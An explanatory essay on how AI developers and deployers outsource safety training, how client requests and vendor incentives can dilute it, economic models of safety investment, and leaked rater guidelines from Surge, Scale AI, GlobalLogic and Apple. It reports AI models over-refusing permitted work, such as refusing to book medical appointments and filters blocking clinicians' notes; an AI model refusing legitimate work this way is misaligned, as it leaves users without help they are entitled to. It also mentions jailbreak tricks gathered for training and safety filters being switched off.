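# Outsourced safety training for AI systems and how client preferences change it

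## How safety training is bought, and what it means to dilute it

Safety training teaches an AI model which requests to refuse, which to answer with care, and how. The companies that develop large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do some of this work themselves. They also pay outside vendors to write example answers, judge the model's replies and try to provoke bad ones. Hospitals, banks and government departments then buy finished models whose safety behaviour others have already set. In both purchases the client, meaning whoever pays, can ask for less safety training. No study follows a client's request through to a deployed model's behaviour, and the available evidence covers each step separately, so it is hard to establish whether clients do ask for less or whether the resulting model is any less safe.

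### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only on web text mostly continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing. Developers add that habit in stages, starting with written guidelines that tell raters, the people who judge the model's answers, which answers count as safe. One top-level document of this sort is public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or business customer can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule forbids helping with a bomb, while the default against insulting the user gives way if the user asks to be roasted. The guidelines also pair good and bad answers to the same prompt. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should provide it, and opening with the ethics of tobacco counts as a violation. The working rules that vendors' raters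 receive are usually confidential, though some have leaked.

Next come example answers. Somebody writes a prompt and the answer the model ought to give, and the developer fine-tunes the model on thousands of such pairs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} \log p\left(a_{i,k} \mid q_i, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,k-1}\right)$$

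Here N is the total number of ordinary and safety training examples, q is a prompt, a is the desired answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer. Reducing L makes the desired answers more likely. The formula treats refusals like any other answer, so the model learns to refuse a request for help making a bomb the same way it learns to summarise an email, by imitating examples. The contents of the safety set therefore largely determine what the model will refuse.

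The set of safety examples can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 result in which a model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely after training on data that contained about 5% refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used a larger share, with 4,000 safety prompts to 16,000 ordinary ones. The contents of the set also vary. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA collected unsafe prompts, including known tricks for talking a model out of its rules, and balanced them with safe ones. It paired prompts about self-harm with templates that encourage the use of suicide prevention helplines.

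Preference data comes after that. Raters look at two or more answers to one prompt and record which is better. The developer trains a second model, a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that score well. *RISA* (2026) credits the full sequence of demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. A newer OpenAI recipe shows how the scoring can work. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give every answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

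$$r = h \cdot s$$

In a made-up example, a full recipe for a dangerous device has h = 1 and s = 0, so it earns nothing. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but not very helpful, with s = 1 and h = 0.2, so it earns 0.2. An answer that explains the general principle, leaves out the operational detail and points to a legitimate source might earn 0.6. The model drifts towards the third kind of answer because it earns the most. Anyone who rewrites the rules that determine s therefore changes what the model learns, even if the prompts stay the same.

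Runtime filters are separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs while it runs, without changing its training. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes the filters on its Azure cloud service, which sort text into four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and by default block anything of medium severity or above.

To a user, a filter and a trained refusal can look the same. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Mujtaba (2026) complained that a model kept refusing to book medical appointments even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest setting. One respondent blamed a built-in layer that customers cannot configure. A Microsoft moderator thought the newer models were stricter. Moving the service to a different Microsoft region apparently fixed the problem, but nobody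 in the thread established why.

### The two purchases

In one kind of purchase, a developer buys safety data and ratings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a scorecard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Anthropic discloses neither the vendors nor the instructions it gives them, and scored zero on both. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report, puts the volume at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges over eleven months.

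The best overview of the vendors comes from SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational corporations. Its March 2026 study by Silva, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, cites a business database that lists almost 500 firms in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such firms. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva worked from public sources, so the true numbers are probably higher. But the count covers all kinds of data work, including labelling street scenes for self-driving cars, and does not show how many of these firms sell safety training.

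Vendors depend on their clients far more than their clients depend on them. Silva reports cases in which a single client accounts for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Appen, one of the largest data work firms, got about 30% of its revenue from Google when Google ended their contract in 2024. Outsiders can see little of this, and recently they have seen less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the most opaque subjects.

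In the other kind of purchase, a deployer buys a model that a supplier has already trained or configured. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use with its staff, customers or the public. Often it rents the model through a cloud service and adjusts the settings. Microsoft lets every customer loosen the four main filters until they block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off, even partly. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new managed customers. A deployer may also pay a supplier to fine-tune the model for its purposes, and a large buyer such as a government can negotiate its own terms.

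When a developer cuts back the safety data it orders, this changes the model itself and so affects everyone who uses it. A deployer's changes normally affect only its own users.

### When fewer refusals are an improvement

A client can ask for fewer refusals without asking for less safety, because models and filters also refuse things they should allow. Too much safety training can cause this over-refusal. *RISA* cites earlier work in which a small amount of safety data made a model safer, while an excess made it refuse harmless prompts.

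Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, describes a problem at Müller's company, which makes transcription software for doctors and was extending it to psychiatrists. Microsoft's self-harm filter kept blocking phrases that clinicians have to write down, such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied". Müller asked for a full exemption, for authenticated clinicians only, and warned that the company would otherwise have to change provider. The request seems reasonable, even though it is a client using a commercial threat to get a safety measure removed. A Microsoft moderator agreed that the statements were necessary and harmless, and listed what Microsoft generally expects before granting an exception, including verified clinician identity, audit logs and documented patient consent.

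Developers loosen their own rules for the same reason. OpenAI's old policy on illicit behaviour had the model refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or too closely resembled one that did. Under the revision that Yuan and colleagues describe, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a question about how car thieves work now gets a broad overview. They also compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using prompts drawn from about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests. The version trained the new way was safer on ambiguous prompts, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful. This is decent evidence that fewer flat refusals need not mean more harm, but it does not isolate the effect of the looser rule, because the training method changed as well. The graders also judged safety by OpenAI's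 own content policy. If they used the revised text, any answer it newly allowed would count as safe by definition.

A client's complaint about over-refusal still needs checking. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question-answering in nine languages, GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44% of open-ended questions and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, though GPT-4o's rate reached 2% in Zulu. The test used benchmark questions rather than notes from a psychiatric ward, so its results do not contradict Müller. But a buyer who says that current models won't discuss ordinary medicine should have to show examples of those refusals.

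### Dilution and its causes

Dilution means a reduction in the scope, strictness, amount or enforcement of safety training, judged against a stated earlier version or standard. The comparison matters because not every removed refusal is dilution. A change that lets the model give an answer the standard forbids is dilution, whatever the client's reasons, but removing a refusal the standard never called for brings the model closer to the standard.

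A dated text such as the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* can serve as the baseline. However, OpenAI admits in the document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, so a model that falls short of the text may never have met it. The sound comparisons are therefore between new and old rules and between new and old models, not between a new model and an old text.

Dilution can happen in three ways. In a *requested reduction*, the client asks for less safety training. In a *delivery shortfall*, the vendor supplies less than the client specified. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that Brazilian workers who judged posts and adverts for Meta through Appen, at 40 items an hour, often used ChatGPT to classify them. Those workers were fact-checking, but people rating model answers for safety training could take the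 same shortcut under the same pressure. In *fine-tuning erosion*, someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose, and some of its safety behaviour is lost as a side effect.

The causes of dilution can overlap. A client that cuts the price without changing the specification may well get less than it specified, even though it never asked for a reduction.

### An invented example: the hospital chatbot

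Suppose a hospital orders a chatbot for its patients. The case and its numbers are invented. In its specification, the hospital asks the vendor for 10,000 safety examples, each reviewed for six minutes, with 2,000 in each of five categories: self-harm, dangerous doses of medicine, illegal drugs, domestic violence, and other patients' records. The order is large by the standards of published experiments, enough to make up 5% of a training set of 200,000 examples. Before delivery, the hospital makes four changes.

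The client drops violence at home because it believes a hospital chatbot shouldn't deal with the subject. The vendor makes up the difference by supplying 2,500 examples in each remaining category. The total is still 10,000, so the change doesn't appear on the invoice. The model now handles violence at home using only what its original developer taught it, which may not be adequate. Detecting the change requires both versions of the specification and a count of delivered examples by category.

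The hospital also loosens a rule. The old guidelines had the chatbot refuse every question about how much of a medicine is dangerous. The new ones let it give the maximum daily dose and the warning signs of an overdose. If the person mentions wanting to die, it gives a helpline number instead. By the standard of not helping anyone hurt themselves, this looks like a correction of over-refusal, since a parent whose toddler has got into the paracetamol needs an answer. Without the exception for people who want to die, the same edit would be dilution. The evidence is in the version history of the guidelines, ideally with a reason beside each edit, and in the examples whose approved answer changed between versions.

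Then it halves the review time. Reviewing 10,000 examples takes 1,000 hours at six minutes each and 500 hours at three. The guidelines and the number of examples stay the same, so the paperwork shows no problem even though more bad examples get through. Task timestamps would reveal the change, as would a drop in the share of examples that reviewers send back. Either party may hold those records. A worker at the outsourcing firm Sama told Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that everything in their work for Meta except time tracking ran on Meta's own software. Timestamps also cannot show who decided to cut the time. They would look the same if the vendor had done it quietly to protect its margin, which would be a delivery shortfall, so only the correspondence can distinguish the two cases.

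Finally, the hospital turns off the self-harm filter. This removes the layer that would have caught the model's mistakes, including any that the other three changes introduced, but it doesn't dilute the training itself, because the model still refuses whatever it learned to refuse. On a service like Microsoft's, each filter configuration is a named object attached to a deployment, and every response can carry a label showing the category, the severity and whether the filter blocked it. However, a setting in a single request can override the deployment's setting, so an inspector needs the configuration, the request logs and a record of the approval that Microsoft requires for turning the filter off.

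Such logs exist only if logging is left on. In the Anthropic case that The Next Web reported, the flag that disabled the bioweapon filters on the contractor platforms also disabled their logging, so the company had to review the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. Microsoft's "annotate only" setting, which also needs approval, avoids this by labelling content without blocking it.

Suppose the hospital makes none of these changes, but a year later has the model fine-tuned on its appointment calls. The specification, guidelines, timestamps and filter settings would all be in order, even if the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. The only way to find out would be to test the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

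## What economic theory predicts

A client like that hospital will ask for less safety training if it gains by doing so, and a vendor will supply less than it promised if it can keep the savings. Economists have modeled both. Two recent models of the AI industry explain how much safety the paying side will buy, so they bear on requested reductions. Two models from the 1990s explain delivery shortfalls, where a contractor delivers less than the buyer wanted. None of the four explains fine-tuning erosion.

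### Safety bought in two stages

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a product that passes through two hands. A general developer builds a model and brings its safety to a level b₀. A specialist then adapts the model to some use, such as a medical chatbot, and raises its safety to b₁. The finished product earns r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share d of that revenue, the specialist receives the rest, and each pays for its own work:

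$$U_{\text{dev}} = d\,r\,b_1 - c_0 b_0^2 \qquad U_{\text{spec}} = (1-d)\,r\,b_1 - c_1 (b_1 - b_0)^2$$

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is, and the squares make each further improvement cost more than the last.

The way to solve this is to start with whoever moves last. One more unit of safety brings the specialist (1−d)r and costs it 2c₁(b₁−b₀) at the margin, so it stops where the two are equal. It therefore adds the same amount whatever the developer has done. The developer can work this out in advance. Each unit it adds will raise final safety by one unit, which is worth dr to it, at a marginal cost of 2c₀b₀. Hence

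$$b_0 = \frac{d\,r}{2c_0} \qquad b_1 = b_0 + \frac{(1-d)\,r}{2c_1}$$

With r = 1, equal shares and both cost constants at 1, each party contributes 0.25 and earns 3/16, and final safety is 0.5. If the paying side values safety half as much (r = 1/2), each contributes 0.125 and final safety also halves, to 0.25. This is the simplest form of a requested reduction, because nobody cheats and the supplier supplies what the client will pay for.

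The quantity r measures what people will pay for safety, which can be very different from how much harm an unsafe product does. If a hospital can't tell a safe chatbot from a dangerous one, r will be low even when the danger is great.

### How a weak minimum standard can backfire

Suppose the law requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.45. This seems harmless because the market already delivers 0.5.

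But the law raises what a developer earns by doing no safety work. Without the law, the specialist would add its usual 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue would be 0.125. With the law, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.45, and the developer's half is 0.225. This is more than the 0.1875 (3/16) the developer earned by investing, so it stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The specialist accepts this because it still makes 0.225 − 0.2025 = 0.0225, slightly more than it would make by leaving the market.

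With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before, and a product that meets a floor of 0.5 or more can't be less safe than the old one.

The example agrees with a general theorem that Laufer and colleagues prove: for any d strictly between 0 and 1, some floor below the market level will reduce safety if it binds only the specialist. However, the developer withdraws completely only if d stays fixed. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the floor is 0.49 and the parties choose d again to maximise their joint payoff. The developer's share rises to about 88%, the developer still invests 0.245, and safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49.

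Floors on both parties work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, with revenue split equally, final safety is 1 and each party earns 1/4 instead of 3/16. Both would like to agree to this without a law, but once the developer has contributed its 0.5, the specialist does best by breaking the agreement and adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry. A private contract could also work if someone could check the result and enforce the contract.

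A single hospital's contract is unlikely to trigger the backfiring effect, because a general developer sells to many customers and probably wouldn't redesign its model for one of them. A rule that covers a whole industry might trigger it. In one simulation with a developer and three specialists, a minimum safety standard that applied only to the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields.

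### Clients that compete and pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the provider, suffer the lost reputation or penalties from such accidents. The provider first decides how many safety examples to train on, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm can add its own safety examples before competing for customers. A firm thus pays for extra safety either directly or through the fee.

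Accidents become rarer as the number of examples grows, but ever more slowly. Write N for the effective number of examples behind a firm's model and L for the profit it would lose to accidents if N were 1. Its losses are then L/N^β, where β describes how quickly training helps. If each example costs λ, the firm wants

$$N = \left(\frac{\beta L}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

With the invented values β = 1, L = $4 million and λ = $1, the client wants 2,000 examples. If the provider's general training is worth 1,500 examples to the client, it buys another 500. If accidents would cost the client only a quarter as much, it wants 1,000 and buys none, because the general training already provides more than that. Again the client asks for less because it has less at stake, although here demand falls more slowly than the stakes do.

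Competition between the firms mostly increases safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so firms generally buy more safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. But fierce competition also shrinks each firm's profits, which can reduce its spending on safety. The provider may also invest too little, because it captures only part of the benefit its work brings to the firms. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they bargain with the provider separately.

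Weak minimum standards don't backfire in this model. In the example above, a floor of 1,800 changes nothing, since the firm would reach 2,000 anyway. A floor of 2,500 raises the total to 2,500, unless the firm decides the technology is no longer worth using. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues partly to their quadratic costs, and the algebra supports this. Tsoy's firm aims for a fixed total and makes up whatever the provider leaves out, with or without a law, whereas Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount and makes up for the developer's shortfall only when the law requires it.

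Tsoy's version of diminishing returns seems closer to real safety training, where a small share of refusals can provide most of the safety benefit. So a weak standard could backfire, but one should probably not expect every weak standard to do so.

### Quality that a contract cannot describe

Both of these models assume that buyers get the safety they pay for. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) drop that assumption in *The Proper Scope of Government*. They ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. Their reasoning applies to any buyer whose contract leaves out important things.

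The contractor can put effort e into cutting costs. This saves it an amount s(e), but also lowers quality by q(e), in ways that the contract is too vague to forbid. The best level of effort for buyer and contractor together satisfies the left-hand condition below. The contractor chooses by the right-hand one:

$$s'(e) - q'(e) = 1 \qquad\qquad s'(e) = 1$$

The contractor ignores the marginal loss of quality, q′(e), because the buyer bears all of it. Suppose that spending e on cutting costs saves the contractor s(e) = 4√e and reduces quality by q(e) = e, all in thousands of dollars. The joint optimum is e = 1, where the contractor saves 4 and spends 1, and the buyer loses 1 in quality, for a net gain of 2. But the contractor prefers e = 4, where it saves 8 and spends 4, because it then gains 4 instead of 3. The buyer loses 4 in quality, so their combined net gain is zero.

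A safety vendor could behave like this by hiring raters who know little about self-harm, or by filling its quota with near-copies of easy prompts, and still deliver the right number of examples. This is effectively a delivery shortfall, but a breach of contract might be hard to prove because the client never managed to write down what it wanted.

Hart and colleagues' prison cases show how this happens, and how hard it is to separate the effects of a vague contract from those of a breached one. A company called ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey by underbidding a rival, partly on the assumption that it would pay lower wages. The contract specified the types of worker ESMOR should hire, but its terms still allowed the company to hire guards whose previous work was guarding goods in warehouses. A riot broke out in June 1995. ESMOR had also clearly violated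 the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service had done little about it, so better drafting alone would not have solved the problem.

In the model, contracting out always costs less, but quality may go up or down. A contractor has a stronger incentive than an employee to find improvements, because it can bargain for a share of their value and the buyer can't easily replace it. In-house work is better when the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings and contractors have no great advantage in making improvements.

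By contrast, Hart and colleagues consider weapons suitable for outsourcing. Cutting corners on a weapon could do a lot of damage, but the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. Safety training has elements of both cases. A client can require that a model refuse 500 listed prompts and test whether it does, but good judgement about unforeseen prompts is harder to specify.

The model fits AI vendors imperfectly in two respects. Hart and colleagues assume that the parties are locked together, whereas a large AI developer can choose among many data firms. Google's break with Appen shows that the threat to leave is real, which should discourage shortfalls in quality. But the buyer in the model sees the decline in quality and can't prove it in court, whereas a client for safety data may not notice the decline and would then have no reason to switch vendors.

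### Paying for what can be counted

A vendor can also fall short without anyone deciding to cut quality. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In its leading example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing. Similarly, a factory worker on piece rates produces more items, but of lower quality.

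Suppose that one more unit of effort on the measured task is worth V to the employer, and that it displaces x units of effort on an unmeasured task worth W each. Leaving aside risk and errors of measurement, the best piece rate is

$$p = V - xW$$

If V is 1, x is 0.5 and W is 1.5, the employer should pay 0.25 per unit, a quarter of what the measured work is worth. If W is 2, it should pay nothing per unit. When measurement is noisy and workers dislike risk, a positive rate should be lower still, because per-unit pay makes their income depend on luck.

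Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for work that is worthless without the unmeasured part. If the two kinds of effort compete directly for the worker's attention, a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk, because any reward for the measured task would draw all the effort to it. They assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks, which seems plausible for a salaried specialist but less so for an anonymous worker on an online platform.

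Rating model answers fits this description well. A client can count the judgements and measure speed by setting a time limit on each item, but nobody can easily observe whether the rater thought about the answer. The theory predicts that a vendor paid per item will deliver the full number of items but put too little thought into them. The client's payment terms cause this shortfall, even though the client did not ask for lower quality.

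The obvious remedies for the two contractor problems can conflict. Hart and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the client should specify more, for example by fixing the number of examples in each category. But if the client ties payment to those numbers, Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect the vendor to neglect whatever the numbers don't measure. They suggest dividing the jobs by how easily the employer can measure them. One team could be paid for each example it writes, while another reviews the difficult examples for fixed pay.

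### What the assumptions leave out

In both economic models of AI, the second firm can add safety but not remove it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, b₁ is never below b₀, and in Tsoy's, a firm can buy more examples but can't remove any. The models therefore exclude deployers that deliberately strip out safety behaviour or damage it by accident while fine-tuning for something else.

Measuring safety with a single number also obscures changes in what the training covers, such as the invented hospital's decision to drop domestic violence from it. Tsoy has an extension that handles this better, with separate accident costs and examples for each safety property. It implies that a client will buy nothing extra in a category where accidents cost it nothing, however much they harm other people. This prediction is more useful than one of a general fall in safety, because an outsider could check a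 specification for it.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that more safety always brings in more revenue. The medical transcription company that was ready to leave its provider over blocked phrases is a counterexample. They solve a version with performance as a second quality, in which building both into one product can cost extra, but customers in that version still pay more for every additional unit of safety.

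A small change to their basic model shows the effect of over-refusal. If revenue is b₁ − b₁²/2 instead of b₁, each further bit of strictness is worth less to customers, and worth nothing once b₁ reaches 1. With equal shares and the same costs, the same steps give a final level of about 0.31 instead of 0.5. Part of that fall might be dilution and part might be the removal of refusals that no sensible standard required, but the final level alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

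Tsoy responds to the over-refusal problem by arguing that more examples can only help, because they teach a model the right balance between safety and usefulness. This is reasonable if the training set includes plenty of harmless prompts with helpful answers. If the set contains only refusals, however, adding more examples can increase over-refusal.

### When a client would ask for more

In Tsoy's model, a client asks for more safety training when accidents become more expensive for it and training can prevent them. Damage to the client's reputation is one such expense. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) cites research in which users usually blamed the company, not the chatbot, for the chatbot's failures. So a bank whose assistant insults customers has good reason to pay for stricter training. The incentive is much weaker if the victim is a stranger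 to the company or never learns that an AI system was involved.

Reputation also can't do much if the client can't recognise a safer model. Kaltenpoth and Müller compare the problem to the used-car market, where buyers who can't judge quality won't pay extra for it, so sellers of good cars leave the market. A deployer may want more safety and still choose the cheaper supplier because both make the same promises. Tests before purchase would help if the testers had no stake in a good result.

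Liability is the other source, and its effect depends on whether it is new. Tsoy finds that if a regulator shifts part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the amount of safety training stays the same, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees. Additional liability does increase safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents in question. If it can't, the liability mainly reduces everyone's profits, and spending on safety may also fall.

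Even well-targeted liability can lead clients to request the wrong kind of safety training. A hospital that must pay for dangerous answers, but loses nothing when its chatbot turns away a worried parent, will want more refusals of every kind. A company that sells software to psychiatrists loses customers over needless refusals, so it will want fewer. One client may well ask for stricter answers about drug doses and looser ones about suicide in the same request.

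## What leaked instructions to raters show

Outsiders rarely see a client's request for stricter or looser answers, but since late 2024 journalists have obtained several of the documents that raters work from, through leaks or from online folders that a vendor had left open. These documents are more direct evidence about a model's training than a theory of what clients want, because they contain the rules written for raters to apply.

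A change loosens the guidelines if raters must accept answers they used to mark as violations, and tightens them if raters must reject answers they used to accept. Some edits move a topic to a new heading, and whether they loosen or tighten the guidelines depends on how raters handle topics under that heading.

### How vendors build a specification

Surge AI is a data-labelling company whose subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, hires contractors to train models such as Claude. In July 2025 the magazine Inc. reported on a set of Surge's safety guidelines, last updated a year earlier. According to Futurism's summary, the guidelines cover topics such as medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content, and rely largely on contrasting examples. In one, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that gay people all want to push an agenda on everyone else, but should agree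 to tell a joke about gay people as long as it isn't insulting and doesn't put them at risk.

The guidelines treat crime in a similar way. The chatbot should not answer a user who asks how to break into an office building, but it may describe in general terms how to avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. Similar rules apply to 3D-printed guns. Raters therefore have to judge how general an answer is as well as what it is about, much as they do under OpenAI's revised rule on illicit behaviour. This is difficult because even general advice, such as looking for an unsecured entrance, can tell a user how to break in. The guidelines also discourage help with anything illegal but don't specify which jurisdiction's law applies.

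Rules of this kind are easy to loosen quietly. A client that wanted franker answers about burglary could keep the heading and the rule and replace the example with a more detailed one. The table of contents and the length would stay the same, so somebody would have to compare the approved answers one by one to find the change.

Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". That age and the 2024 date could both be right if Surge first wrote the document much earlier and kept updating it. If it was purely for internal research, no client ordered these rules, so they are evidence of how Surge thinks about safety rather than what any developer wanted. Without an earlier version to compare, it is unclear whether Surge had been making the rules stricter or looser.

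Scale AI, another large vendor, has a 46-page document called "Air Galoshes Safety SFT". SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes other Scale documents that anyone could open online. At least seven were manuals for contractors working on Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, with instructions for dealing with weaknesses such as its trouble with complex questions. Files for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covered at least ten projects, including a set of 700 prompts for improving conversation on a wide range of topics. Files for Meta included standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond.

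Those projects were mostly about quality, not safety, but they show that a developer's orders reach a vendor as many narrow jobs, each with its own manual. This makes any single leaked manual hard to interpret. If it doesn't cover a subject, the client may have dropped that subject or given it to another project or vendor.

### The rule on repeating a user's words

The clearest example of a loosened rule involves Google's AI systems. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, employs people to rate their answers. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that GlobalLogic had given these raters new guidelines in April. Repeating hateful or sexually explicit material no longer counted as a safety violation if the user had supplied it. The model still wasn't supposed to generate such material unprompted.

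This change can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a user pastes in an abusive message from a neighbour and asks for a translation. One answer translates the whole message, including the slurs, and another declines. OpenAI's scoring formula, which multiplies helpfulness (h) by safety (s), illustrates the effect, although Google may score answers quite differently. If repeating the slurs counts as a violation, the translation has h = 1 and s = 0 and scores 0, so it loses to a refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1, which scores 0.2. Once repetition stops counting as a violation, the translation's s rises to 1 and it wins by 1 to 0.2.

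The new rule is better in this example, because someone who receives threats in a foreign language needs to understand them. The old rule would also have penalised a model for quoting a hateful leaflet to explain what was wrong with it. But the new rule, as the Guardian described it, depends on who introduced the words, not on why the user wants them repeated. So it would also let a model comply when a user types a slur and asks it to repeat the word fifty times. The change dilutes the earlier guidelines, though much of it probably corrects over-refusal.

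Google denied that its policy had changed, and its public rules give the denial some support. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* bar outputs that describe explicit sexual acts, including erotic content, while allowing for context such as educational or artistic use. This wording is the same in an older and a newer copy of Google's rules. But it makes no exception for material that the user typed first, and a pornographic paragraph is still an output when the model repeats it. If the policy did not change, the April guidelines let through some answers that it forbids, unless raters had another way to mark them down.

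In December 2024, Google added a clause to its prohibited-use policy for generative AI that allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. This could explain why Google's raters would stop penalising a slur in a history lesson, but not a rule that excuses repeating users' slurs in general, because most users who type a slur are not teaching history.

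It is also unclear who wanted the April wording. The raters would have received the same document whether Google asked for the reduction or GlobalLogic wrote its own interpretation of a policy that Google considered unchanged.

Another change at GlobalLogic came more clearly from Google. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes an internal Google directive, which TechCrunch saw in December 2024. Raters could previously skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. The directive told them to stop skipping these prompts, rate the parts they understood, and note what they didn't know. This raised worries that Gemini would give people wrong information about subjects such as healthcare.

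The directive did not change the definition of a safe answer, but it weakened the check on whether answers met it. A rater with no medical training can see that a reply about a child's dose of paracetamol is polite and clear, but may well miss that the dose is wrong. Because GlobalLogic limits the time for each task, the rater may not have time to look it up. The note about missing expertise helps only if somebody reads it and sends the answer to a person with the right knowledge. The directive is the best-documented case here of a client itself asking for less careful review, though it can be defended on the ground that laypeople's opinions on clarity are useful even for medical answers.

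### Apple's two versions

Apple's guidelines are unusual because a journalist saw two dated versions. TransPerfect, a translation company, employs about 200 people in Barcelona to work on Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI system for phones and computers. In September 2025 Politico compared the guidelines these workers used from 2024 until early 2025 with a set Apple issued in March 2025. The fullest summary is 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. MobileSyrup (2025) adds that the new version still counted discrimination as harmful, and the news-summary site Particle News gives the name of a new category about Apple's own brand.

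| Subject | What changed in March 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Intolerance" and "systemic racism" | Apple removed both sections | Possibly looser |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan | Apple added them to a list of sensitive topics that already had LGBTQ+ rights and gun control on it | Reclassified |
| Prompts that stereotype groups | Apple asked for extra scrutiny | Tighter |
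| Apple, its executives and its reputation | Apple created the category "Apple Brand Impacts" | Tighter |
| Donald Trump | Apple gave raters more detailed instructions | Same behaviour wanted from the model |

The removed sections attracted the most attention, and they are where the rules were most likely weakened. But we can't tell from a deleted heading how many verdicts changed. A racist insult that would have failed under the rule against intolerance presumably still fails under the rule against discrimination. The verdict is more likely to have changed for an answer that disparages a group without calling for anyone to treat it worse, or that denies that racism can be built into institutions. Checking this would require answers that raters had judged under both versions.

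The new entries on the list of sensitive topics are harder still to interpret, because labeling a topic sensitive doesn't forbid it. Suppose a user asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. If raters take "sensitive" to mean that they should check the facts with particular care, the label makes the model safer. If they take it to mean that a good answer presents both sides, they may prefer a vague discussion of the controversy to a plain "no", making the model worse at something very important. Politico reported that Apple wanted greater care around these topics, which is compatible with both interpretations. Reclassifying a topic as sensitive therefore shouldn't be counted as either loosening or tightening the rules.

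The brand category fits Tsoy's economic model rather well. In the model, a client pays for extra safety in the categories where accidents cost it money, and an assistant that insults Apple's executives embarrasses Apple and hardly anyone else. But this is weak support for the model, because it is only one example and nearly every company would want its assistant to avoid insulting its executives.

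Politico linked the changes to Trump's return to office and noted that the administration had attacked companies, including Apple, over their DEI policies. Apple called any claim that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said it regularly updates the topics its vendors evaluate. Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's co-chief executive, also called the claims completely false, and said that the company had received more than 70 updates over the past year and that none had changed any policy. Politico noted that Shawe had not specified which claims were false.

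Neither company denied the individual edits. AppleInsider, which thought Politico had turned a routine update into a political story, observed that the two companies had denied a change of "policy", the word Politico used. The edits and the denials can both be genuine, because Apple's published principles are very general and may have stayed the same while the instructions to raters changed. But raters in Barcelona use the instructions to decide whether an answer passes, so for them a change to the instructions is a change of policy.

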